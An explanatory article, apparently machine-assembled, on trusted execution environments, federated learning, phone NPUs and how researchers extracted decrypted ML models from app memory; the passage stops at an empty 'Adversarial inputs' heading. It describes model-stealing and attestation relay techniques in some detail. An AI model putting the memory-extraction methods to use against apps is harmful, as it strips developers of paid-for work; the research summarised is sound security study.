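# Trusted execution environments and the protection of machine learning models on edge devices

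## What trusted execution environments, federated learning and edge accelerators are

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory and code the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or change. Phone makers have long used TEEs to hold fingerprint templates, payment keys and the keys to copy-protected films. They are now also used to protect machine learning models. Companies now run neural networks, and sometimes train them, on phones, cameras and other edge devices, meaning hardware that sits with the user rather than in a data centre. A network that runs on a phone has to be stored on the phone, and the company that paid to train it may not want the phone's owner to copy it.

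A TEE might serve several purposes here, such as keeping the model secret, keeping the user's data private, or letting a remote party check that a computation ran as agreed. A design can achieve one of these and do nothing for the others, so when a TEE is said to "protect" a system, it helps to ask what it protects and from whom.

### Models and what an attacker can do with them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of numbers $W$, adds another list $b$, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

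$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

The entries of $W$ and $b$ across all the layers are the model's weights. In training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. Inference is the use of the finished network, with the weights fixed. Training is usually the expensive part, and it produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file gets the result of the training without paying for it.

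White-box access to a model means having its weights, which lets someone retrain it for a new purpose, use its gradients to search for weaknesses instead of relying on trial and error, and run it as often as they like without being monitored. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. They have to submit queries one at a time, and the owner may be able to limit, log or charge for them.

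Model stealing is building a copy, called a surrogate model, that performs about as well as someone else's model. With white-box access, the thief only has to copy the file. With black-box access, the thief sends in many inputs, records the answers, and trains a surrogate to give the same ones. Researchers judge the surrogate either by its accuracy on the task or by how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included. Hiding the weights does not prevent black-box stealing, because a phone's owner must still receive answers for the model to be useful. The most a TEE can do for the model's owner is therefore to reduce the phone owner's access from white-box to black-box. A natural test of any of these defences is whether an attacker does better than someone with only black-box access.

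In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to determine whether it was in a model's training set. The attack can succeed because models tend to fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident answer is evidence of membership. If the training set came from a clinic for one disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

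The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result. Take a randomised procedure $M$, such as a training run with noise in it, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

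With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the result would have been nearly as likely without your data. This directly limits membership inference. When $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of non-members can correctly catch at most about 2.7% of members. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the same formula allows the attacker to catch nearly all of them, so a large $\varepsilon$ guarantees very little, though actual attacks may catch far fewer. Trainers usually meet the condition by capping the size of each person's contribution and adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. A TEE does not provide this protection because it hides a computation only while it runs, whereas differential privacy limits what people can learn from the finished model after it leaves the TEE.

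### Federated rounds and neural chips

Federated learning trains one shared model for many devices without letting the organiser read any one device's data. In a typical round, the server picks a group of available phones and sends each of them the current weights. Each phone trains briefly on its own data and returns only the change in the weights. The server combines the changes, usually as a weighted average, and the next round starts from the new model. Data such as photographs and typed messages stays on the phone, although the changes can leak something about it. A drawback for the organiser is that, in the ordinary form of the method, every participating phone gets white-box access to the model.

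A neural processing unit (NPU) is a small accelerator in a phone or other device, built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. It combines many multiply-and-add circuits, often working on short integers, and computes a layer faster and with less energy than the main processor. On a typical phone, the software that drives the NPU runs in the rich execution environment (REE), which is everything on the device outside the TEE. The NPU is therefore separated from the TEE's protected memory, and much of the research on shielding models tries to work around this separation.

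### How a TEE works

The first requirement of a TEE is isolation. The processor labels some memory as protected, and circuits check every access against the label. TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and embedded devices, divides the system into a secure world and a normal world. Each memory request is marked with the world it came from, and the hardware blocks normal-world requests for secure memory. The check has to cover devices as well as software such as the operating system, because a network card, graphics chip or other accelerator can read memory directly, without going through the processor's cores.

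Access checks may be enough to protect data inside the chip, but many TEEs encrypt data when it travels along wires to separate memory chips. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the data, but it doesn't stop an attacker from replacing it with an older copy. Suppose a protected program counts the questions a user has asked and cuts the user off at a thousand. An attacker who can write to the memory chips could save the encrypted count when it is three and put it back later, and the old value would still decrypt correctly. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, 2022) therefore distinguishes encryption from integrity, which is protection against tampering, and from freshness, which is protection against replay.

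The first version of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) had all of these. SGX creates enclaves, which are protected regions of memory inside a program. It tracked the version of every protected page in a tree of counters, so a stale page would not match its counter, as *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) explains. This limited the protected area to 128 MB. *Security, Performance and Energy Trade-offs of Hardware-assisted Memory Protection Mechanisms* (2019) puts the memory limit at 93.5 MiB. A language model with three billion four-bit weights takes up 1.5 GB, about fifteen times the 93.5 MiB limit.

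A TEE also needs keys tied to the hardware. During manufacture the chip receives a secret that software cannot read, and the processor derives other keys from it. Some of these keys encrypt stored data. In SGX, the processor can derive a key from the chip's secret and a fingerprint of the program requesting it. A different program, or the same program on another chip, cannot decrypt a file encrypted with that key. Other keys are used in attestation to sign statements about what the chip is running.

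The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller TCB has fewer places where a mistake could break that protection. In a diagram from Intel (2024), the boundary for SGX encloses only the enclave within an application. The boundary for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's newer technology, encloses the whole virtual machine, including its operating system, applications and administrator. Both TCBs also include the processor and its firmware, so users must trust the company that made them.

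### One attestation, from code to key

Attestation is a signed hardware report that shows a remote party what code is running in a TEE. Suppose a company wants to run a secret speech model on a machine it does not control. It sends the model encrypted and holds back the decryption key. The details vary between products, but on a server the exchange goes roughly like this.

1. The machine's ordinary software loads the company's program into protected memory. As each page goes in, the TEE folds it into a running hash, $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{page}_i)$, where $H$ is a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. The last value is the program's measurement. Change one byte of the program and the measurement comes out different.
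2. The program starts and generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves the TEE. The company sends over a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The program requests a report. The TEE fills in the measurement, the firmware versions and whether anyone has switched on debugging. One field is free for the program's own use, and there the program puts a hash of its public key and the nonce. A key rooted in the hardware signs the result, which Intel calls a quote.
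4. The program sends the quote to a verifier. The company can run its own or use a service such as Trust Authority, which Intel offers for both SGX and TDX. The verifier follows the signature back to the chip maker, using certificates and other data that the maker publishes. It then compares the measurement with the one the company expects, checks the nonce, and rejects the machine if debugging is on or the firmware is out of date.
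5. If everything matches, the company encrypts the model's decryption key with the program's public key and sends it. Only the program inside the TEE can open it. The program decrypts the model into protected memory and starts answering requests.

The firmware check in the fourth step lets a chip maker recover from a flaw, but only if an update can fix it. Under the procedure in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel issues new signed components, machine owners install them, and remote parties use attestation to see which machines have them. A company can then withhold its key from machines that lack the new components.

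A successful attestation establishes that a genuine chip has loaded certain code, but not that the code is free of bugs, where the machine is or who has it. The lack of information about location and possession has caused problems when servers combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, as they often do. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that attackers can silently divert such a connection to a compromised machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness affected products including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

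How serious this is depends on what the attestation report binds. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak constructions, which put only a nonce in the free field, from robust ones, which also include something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker must first physically attack some genuine machine to defeat a robust construction. It proposes that the organisation running a machine vouch for it, so that the client learns whose hardware is attesting. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead binds the attestation to connection state that exists only for the current session. Both papers start from the observation that a valid identity and a valid attestation prove little if they belong to different machines.

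### The reversal of roles

Most writing about TEEs concerns servers, where a user sends private data to a rented machine and the TEE protects the user from the machine's operator. When a phone holds a company's model, the TEE instead protects the company from the phone's user, who usually bought the phone.

Protection is much harder on a phone than in a cloud data centre, even though the hardware may be similar. A cloud operator has a reputation to lose, installs updates, and keeps the machines in a locked building, whereas the person with the phone can refuse updates, open the case, and take as long as they like. This matters because chip makers do not promise to stop every physical attack. When researchers read secrets from recent Intel servers with a memory interposer, a small board placed between processor and memory, Intel (2025) answered that such attacks were still outside the scope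 of its protection. The locked building makes up for some of this in a data centre. A phone lacks that safeguard, though many phones stack the memory directly on the processor, which makes the wires between them harder to reach.

Breaking one server exposes the data of the people using it, while breaking one phone may also expose a model that is identical on millions of phones, which one person can then publish. A remedy like the one in *TEE Anchor* does not help here either, because the company already knows that the machine belongs to the attacker.

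A phone's TEE can still protect the owner's fingerprints or messages from a malicious app. But success against a malicious app is poor evidence that the same TEE will protect a model from the owner.

### The main types

TrustZone divides a device, and SGX divides a program. A confidential virtual machine instead shields a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the server that hosts it. AMD supports this with SEV-SNP, Intel with TDX, and Arm with its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Nvidia's confidential GPUs extend the protection to the accelerators that run large models.

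Each of these is meant to stop ordinary software from putting old data back into protected memory (a replay attack), so the last column of the table covers the harder case of an attacker with equipment on the wires between processor and memory. The first version of AMD's SEV encrypted memory but had no defence against replay, and SEV-SNP added one, according to *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022).

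| Type | Where | Whom it should keep out | Encrypts memory? | Detects stale memory put back over the wires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | Arm phones and embedded devices | The normal world: main operating system and apps | Not by itself; some chip makers add it | No |
| Intel SGX | Intel PCs from 2015, since dropped; Xeon servers | All software outside the enclave, including the operating system and hypervisor | Yes | Early PC version yes; large-memory server version no |
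| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD EPYC servers from 2021 | Hypervisor, server administrators, other customers | Yes | No |
| Intel TDX | Intel Xeon servers from 2023 | Hypervisor, server administrators, other customers | Yes, with a separate key for each virtual machine | No; an optional check catches altered data, but not an old copy restored whole |
| Arm CCA | Armv9-A designs, from 2021 | Hypervisor, host operating system and TrustZone's secure world | Yes, for memory outside the chip | Depends on the chip maker |
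| Nvidia confidential GPUs | Data-centre GPUs from the H100 of 2022 | Hypervisor and server administrators | Encrypts traffic to the processor; the H100's own memory stays unencrypted inside the GPU package | No |

The hypervisor in the table is the program that runs a server's virtual machines. A confidential GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, and each must verify the other through attestation before data moves between them. Intel offers TDX Connect to keep data confidential on its way from the processor's TEE to the accelerator's.

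TrustZone is the only type of trusted execution environment that is common on phones. It also has the fewest built-in protections, because its architecture requires neither memory encryption nor a standard form of remote attestation. Device makers decide whether to add them.

### Intel's retirement of SGX

For some years SGX was the obvious TEE for research on protecting models, partly because anyone could buy a PC that had it. Intel then removed it from its PC chips, beginning with the 11th generation of Core processors. In January 2022 Intel said it had moved its PC roadmap to other security technologies, while development for Xeon servers would go "full steam ahead".

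In October 2026 Intel announced that it would end SGX on servers as well. Diamond Rapids, the next Xeon generation, will be the last with SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and Intel will focus on TDX. The withdrawal will be slow, because Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and Diamond Rapids is not due until 2027, as ServeTheHome's *Intel Xeon 7 Diamond Rapids Now Slated for 2027* reports.

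The main practical reason is that enclaves are laborious to use. A developer has to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts and work within the enclave's restrictions, whereas existing software can run in a TDX virtual machine largely unchanged. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, points out that customers lose the ability to isolate a small piece of code, because a protected virtual machine brings a full operating system with it. Those who used SGX to verify one particular component will have to rethink their designs. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) list SGX among the building blocks of TDX, and in the original TDX design an SGX enclave turns the hardware's local report into a quote that outsiders can check. Intel will need another way to do this on chips without SGX.

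Many designs for shielding a model on a user's device were tested on SGX, which Intel no longer builds into consumer machines. The results may still be useful for judging the method, but on a phone it would have to run on TrustZone, which has its own memory limits and may or may not have access to the NPU.

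## How training and inference moved onto phones, from 2016

In the mid-2010s, an app that needed a neural network usually sent the user's input to a server, and the model stayed in the data centre. Federated learning moved training onto phones, so companies could train on data that people were reluctant to upload, such as their messages, without collecting it. At about the same time, chip makers began to build neural processing units (NPUs) into phones, which let them run trained models quickly without draining the battery. Both developments put weights on devices that the model's owner does not control, for reasons unrelated to keeping models secret.

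### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and introduced the algorithm that Google and Apple later used. They argued that some of the best training data for phone software exists only on phones. Text messages differ in style from Wikipedia articles, and they need no labelling when a model is learning to predict the next word, because the word the person types next is the correct answer. A typing history also contains passwords and private conversations, which is a good reason not to collect it.

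The simplest way to train a model on data that stays on phones is for each phone to calculate which change to the model would reduce the error on its own examples. The server then averages these changes and updates the model by one small step. This works, but every step requires a round trip over the network. "Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" (2016) assumed that upload speeds would be 1 MB/s or less and that each phone would take part in only a few rounds a day. Computation time was negligible by comparison, since no single phone holds much data. The paper therefore proposed that each phone take many steps locally before sending its result to the server.

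In round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of phones and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$. Phone $k$ divides its $n_k$ examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it moves the weights a short distance $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the error $\ell$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

After a few passes over its data, the phone returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages them, giving each phone an influence proportional to the number of examples it has:

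$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Suppose three phones have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and one weight ends up at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 on them, respectively. The new shared value is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.44$. A plain average would have given 0.37. The phones can also send only the changes. If the weight started the round at 0.3, the changes are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their weighted average is 0.14, which the server adds to 0.3 to get 0.44 again.

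McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks produces a good one. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network 600 images that the other did not see. When the two started from different random weights, their average performed badly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect, so every participant must start each round from the same current weights. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step approach.

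### The first deployments

Google announced its first public test of federated learning in April 2017. McMahan and Ramage (2017), in *Federated Learning*, described a trial in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, which sometimes suggests a search related to what the user is typing. The phone stored the context and whether the user tapped the suggestion, then trained a model on that record. It trained only when it was idle, plugged in and on a free wireless connection. Gboard had over a billion installs by the time *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reported on the finished feature.

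*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) explained how Google ran the system in production. About 10 million phones took part each day across several applications, with up to 10,000 active at once. Phones that met the conditions checked in with the server, which chose a few hundred for each round. Between 6% and 10% of the phones typically dropped out, so the server selected 130% of the number it needed and ignored the stragglers. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, because people charge their phones at night. These conditions could also bias the model, since in some countries most people rarely have unmetered internet access. Google checked for this by testing each finished model on live users, and had seen no problem by then.

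One of these models predicted the next word, an application introduced in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018). It had about 1.4 million weights. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's first guess was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model based on counts of word sequences. Training was about seven times slower than in a data centre, but in live tests the federated model beat one that Google had trained on a server using substitute data.

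Google also used Android's remote attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps, because it wanted phones to take part anonymously and so could not screen them by user account. This partly protected the integrity of the training, since an attacker could not simply simulate many phones that send harmful updates. An attacker with many real phones could still steer the model by typing nonsense into them, a threat that the 2019 paper acknowledged but did not solve.

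Apple followed Google by combining federated learning with differential privacy in iOS 13, released in September 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that December. The uses included teaching Siri to respond only to the phone's owner and improving the QuickType keyboard. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) described Apple's system in detail. As in Google's system, phones had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Their owners also had to have opted in to data collection. Apple's phones selected tasks at random from a published list, rather than being selected by a server as Google's were, and then downloaded the task and any model that came with it.

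Apple often used its system for smaller tasks than training a network. In one case, it tuned about 30 settings that govern how a phone adapts speech recognition to its owner's contacts and vocabulary. Each phone tested candidate settings on its own recordings and reported only how well they worked. Apple's researchers noted that these scores reveal far less about a person than an update to a whole network does.

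### Hiding the updates from the server

An update can reveal to the server which words a person typed, because many language models have some weights that each belong to a single word and change only if that word appears in the training text. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) noted in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the server does not need to see individual updates, because the averaging formula requires only sums. Their protocol, secure aggregation, gives the server only the sum.

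Suppose phone A has an update of 5 and phone B has an update of 7. They agree on a random secret number, say 40, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so numbers wrap around after 99. Phone A adds the secret and sends 45. Phone B subtracts it and gets −33, which wraps around to 67. Both numbers look random to the server. The server adds them and gets 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct total.

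With more phones, every pair shares its own mask. If $x_u$ is the update of phone $u$, and $m_{uv}$ is the mask it shares with phone $v$, it sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} m_{uv} - \sum_{v < u} m_{uv} \pmod R$$

where $R$ is larger than any possible total. Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and all of them vanish from the sum. A mask has to be as long as the update, but the two phones need to agree only on a short seed, which each then expands into the same long string of numbers.

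If phone B loses its connection after agreeing on the mask, the server is left with 45 and cannot remove the 40. The phones therefore split their secrets into shares and distribute them among the group, so that enough of the remaining phones together can reconstruct the masks of one that has dropped out. But phone B may only be slow, and if its message arrives after the server has recovered B's masks, the server can work out B's update. To prevent this, each phone adds another, private mask. For any given phone, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones.

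For about a thousand users with a million 16-bit numbers each, the 2016 design used only 1.73 times as much data to send masked updates as it would take to send them openly. However, the server's work grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limited a group to a few hundred. Google therefore ran the protocol separately in each group and then added the group totals in the ordinary way. Apple did not use secure aggregation, citing the same computational burden. Its phones added noise to their updates and encrypted them, and an aggregation service decrypted and combined them in memory, so users had to trust that service with their noisy individual updates. In a later version of the protocol called SecAgg+, each phone shares masks with only a few others, which reduces the server's work for $N$ phones from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains.

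Secure aggregation also has a weak point in its first step, the key exchange. Phones have no independent way to recognise one another, so they exchange keys through the server, and a malicious server could pose as the other phones. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this tolerable in their 2016 paper because the protocol would still protect against a server that follows the rules but inspects everything it receives. One remedy they suggested was to run the key exchange on a trusted platform with remote attestation. The sum itself may also reveal something about the people whose data it combines, so the keyboard described in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) combines federated learning and secure aggregation with differential privacy.

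### Why an NPU makes inference cheap

Much of the arithmetic in a neural network can be imprecise, so developers can quantise a model by storing each weight as a small integer and multiplying it by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 4, which stands for 0.4. Four bits allow only 16 values. Training the model with this rounding in place helps it compensate for the errors.

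Small integers take up less memory and need smaller circuits. The area of a simple integer multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so about sixteen 8-bit multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. An NPU arranges thousands of these small multipliers in a grid. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs needs four million multiplications, and the grid can do thousands at once because none depends on the result of another. Multipliers also pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. This saves energy because moving a number in from a separate memory chip usually takes far more energy than multiplying it.

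Phones with dedicated neural hardware became prominent in 2017, when Huawei introduced the Kirin 970 and Apple the A11. Apple rated the A11's neural engine at 600 billion operations a second and that of the A17 Pro, released in 2023, at 35 trillion, nearly sixty times as many. Such ratings are hard to compare, because a chip can do more operations a second when each involves fewer bits. Google says it conceived its own phone chip, Tensor, in 2016 and first put it in the Pixel 6 in 2021.

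Performance has kept growing, and makers now tend to state the gain relative to their previous chip. Google described the NPU in the Tensor G5 of 2025 as up to 60% more powerful than its predecessor, and Google's *The Pixel 11 series* reports another 50% for the Tensor G6 of 2026. Apple (2026) says that the A20 Pro, on sale since September in the iPhone 18 Pro, has twice the AI processing power of the A19 Pro and 50% more memory bandwidth. For laptops, Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite family offers 80 trillion operations a second, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines cloud to edge vision for AI*.

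The A20 Pro also moves the memory from on top of the processor to beside it, which improves cooling. The move may make the wires between the two easier for a physical attacker to reach, although both are still in the same package.

### The limit set by memory

More multipliers speed up only some parts of a language model's work. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so it can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to go through all its weights again for each one, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

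A model with 3 billion 4-bit weights takes up 1.5 GB. A phone must read all the weights to generate each token, so if its memory delivers 60 GB a second, it can generate at most about 40 tokens a second. A real phone will be somewhat slower because it must also read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results from the conversation so far. With 2-bit weights, the limit would be about 80 tokens a second.

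Measurements in *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. On a small Arm board running Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using the NPU instead of the main processor made reading the prompt 12.5 times faster but writing the answer only 1.3 times faster. On the main processor alone, reading a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds. A TEE design that cannot use the NPU would therefore be tolerable for writing answers but too slow for long prompts, which is why later researchers worked on sharing the NPU with the TEE.

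Qualcomm advertises up to 220 tokens a second for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. By the same arithmetic, at that speed a chip reading 60 GB a second would have time to read only about 0.27 GB of weights per token. This is plausible for a very small model, or with techniques that produce several tokens for each pass through the weights, but not for a 3-billion-weight model that produces one token per pass.

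### The models on devices in late 2026

Phone makers have mostly settled on models that use 1 to 4 billion weights at a time, largely because of the memory limit. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2025 technical report, describes an on-device model of about 3 billion weights that Apple trained for 2-bit storage. At 2 bits each, the weights would take up roughly 0.75 GB. The model's successor, AFM 3 Core, is the same size. For its most capable devices, Apple has added AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion weights but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

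The usual model on Android is Gemini Nano, which was available on over 140 million devices in April 2026 (Google, 2026). The next generation, Gemini Nano 4, comes in two versions, Fast and Full. They are based on the Gemma 4 models E2B and E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). E2B and E4B refer to about 2 and 4 billion "effective" weights, a count that omits some large lookup tables, so the files are bigger than the names suggest. In 2024, Microsoft introduced Phi Silica, a model with 3.3 billion weights, for Windows laptops.

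Chip makers are preparing for larger models. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) describes an NPU that supports weights as small as 2 bits and has 50% more shared memory than its predecessor. Qualcomm intends it for mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few blocks for each token. Its example model has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token.

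The table shows how much room these models would need at 4 bits per weight. The makers' actual formats vary.

| Model | Total weights | Weights in use at a time | Size at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | All | 1.5 GB |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1–4 billion | 10 GB |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast | About 2 billion effective | Same | At least 1 GB |
| Gemini Nano 4 Full | About 4 billion effective | Same | At least 2 GB |
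| Microsoft Phi Silica | 3.3 billion | All | 1.7 GB |
| Qualcomm's example | 30 billion | About 3 billion | 15 GB |

A model of 10 or 15 GB would fill most of a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps AFM 3 Core Advanced in flash storage and loads only the experts it needs. Flash is slow to read, though. The board that Wang and colleagues used reads about 2 GB a second from storage, so loading 1.5 GB of new experts for every token would take 0.75 seconds per token. Apple's model therefore selects experts when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally. A TEE that protected such a model would have to guard the encrypted copy in storage and decrypt experts as they are loaded, as well as protect the part in memory.

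The value of keeping these weights secret also varies. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 4, so anyone who wants a model close to Gemini Nano 4 can start with those, though Google might still want to hide the changes made by its further training. Apple has not published the weights of its models, so a copy taken from a phone would be worth more to a competitor.

### What participants receive

Federated averaging requires every participant to have the current weights at the start of each round. McMahan and Ramage began their 2017 explanation with "Your device downloads the current model", and in Apple's system the model arrives as an attachment to the task. Google trained its next-word model with 1.5 million users over 3,000 rounds, or about 500 phones a round. Well over a million phones therefore received a version of the model before training finished, and a determined owner could have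 kept a copy.

This hardly mattered at the time, because a network of 1.4 million weights fits into less than 6 MB even at full precision, and Google was going to install the finished version on users' phones anyway. The language models now on phones are about two thousand times larger, and they did not come from federated training. Apple says that it uses no private user data to train its foundation models, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that computing updates on phones limited the size of the models Google could train. The most valuable models are exposed mainly through inference, and device owners soon began to extract models from apps. But a company that wanted to improve such a model by classical federated learning would have to send it to every participant repeatedly.

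Secure aggregation does not prevent this. It hides users' updates from the server, but the server must still send users the weights so that their phones can compute those updates. A phone that takes part in two consecutive rounds can also subtract the old weights from the new ones to obtain the average update, provided the server applied it unaltered. Differential privacy does not protect the model's owner either, because the weights remain useful to a thief.

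A company that wants to withhold the weights from participants has to either run the training inside a TEE on each phone or move it off the phones. Google has now moved some of its training off phones. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted data and attested servers do the training.

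## What device owners could do with the models they held, from 2018

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can download and unpack. A neural network inside it usually sits in a separate file, often with a recognizable extension such as .tflite, for Google's TensorFlow Lite. Unless the developer has encrypted that file, anyone who unpacks the app can copy the model.

### How many apps left their models open

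In *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) trace this line of research to Xu and colleagues, who in 2019 unpacked 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. Developers had encrypted only 19.2% of the models and obfuscated 39.2%. Obfuscation, such as stripping out descriptive text, makes a model harder to understand but does not stop a thief from running it.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, examined 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They found on-device machine learning in 1,468. To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy,

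$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value $i$. Good encryption makes all 256 values about equally common, which brings $H$ close to its maximum of 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues counted a file as encrypted if it scored above 7.99.

By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. Of the 6,522 model files, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper gives 77%. On Google Play, 26% of the machine learning apps had encrypted models, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. One likely reason is that many Chinese apps used models from SenseTime, a face recognition company whose software comes with encryption, so their developers did not have to add it.

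*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same test to models from 56,682 apps and found only 520 encrypted. It reports this as 0.25% of the total, though 520 of the 23,466 models it describes collecting would be 2.2%. Both figures are far below what Sun and colleagues found, perhaps partly because 89% of the apps came from Google Play.

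In the newest survey, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's own system software for iPhones and other devices, including models that filter text messages and predict when a battery will finish charging. They found weights in plain form in 368 of the files. Their scan could have missed others in compressed formats, but the total also includes copies of the same model on different platforms. More than half the files came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so getting them does not require an iPhone.

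### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption protects a model in storage and on its way to the phone, but the processor normally needs the unencrypted $W$ to compute $Wx + b$. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for most uses on a phone. An app with an encrypted model therefore has to obtain the key, decrypt the file into memory and pass the plain weights to the software that runs the network. This normally happens outside the TEE, where an owner who has taken control of the operating system can observe it. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) assumed that an attacker would get any weights that appeared unencrypted in memory the ordinary operating system could read.

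Sun and colleagues tried to extract models from the memory of 82 apps. They used Frida, a common tool for inserting code into a running app, and usually waited until the app was about to release a large block of memory. By then the model was complete and decrypted, and most apps did not erase it before releasing the memory. Their program saved the block and searched it for signs of known model formats. If it found none, it looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

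The researchers managed to start the machine learning feature in only 29 of the 82 apps, partly because many of the others were lending or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). The sample was small and favoured popular models, so this rate is only a rough guide to apps in general. But the extracted models appeared in 347 apps, because many developers license them from the same few suppliers.

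Adding more encryption did not help. One lending app encrypted each of its models and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the plain weights still ended up in memory. The developers of a malware scanner encrypted the list of over a thousand features that its model needed as input, hoping to make the model useless to anyone else. Sun and colleagues intercepted the decryption and recovered the list.

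Encryption does make theft more laborious. In a pilot test for *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the method used by Sun and colleagues failed on nearly half of the encrypted models they tried. Some apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and some of the extracted models lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs needed to run them. The tool presented in *DeMistify* finds the parts of an app that run the model and writes scripts to operate them. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps (83%). With a tool like this, a thief can use the app's own code to prepare inputs and run the model without working out how the developer did it.

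### Copying

The most direct harm from a stolen model is lost income. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, a supplier of face recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $770,000, including $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about staffing. Wang and colleagues say that developing a language model may cost millions of dollars.

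Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies shared a licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. They suspected that many of these uses were illegal. Developers often shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so another company could copy it and use the supplier's software without extracting the model.

### Adversarial inputs

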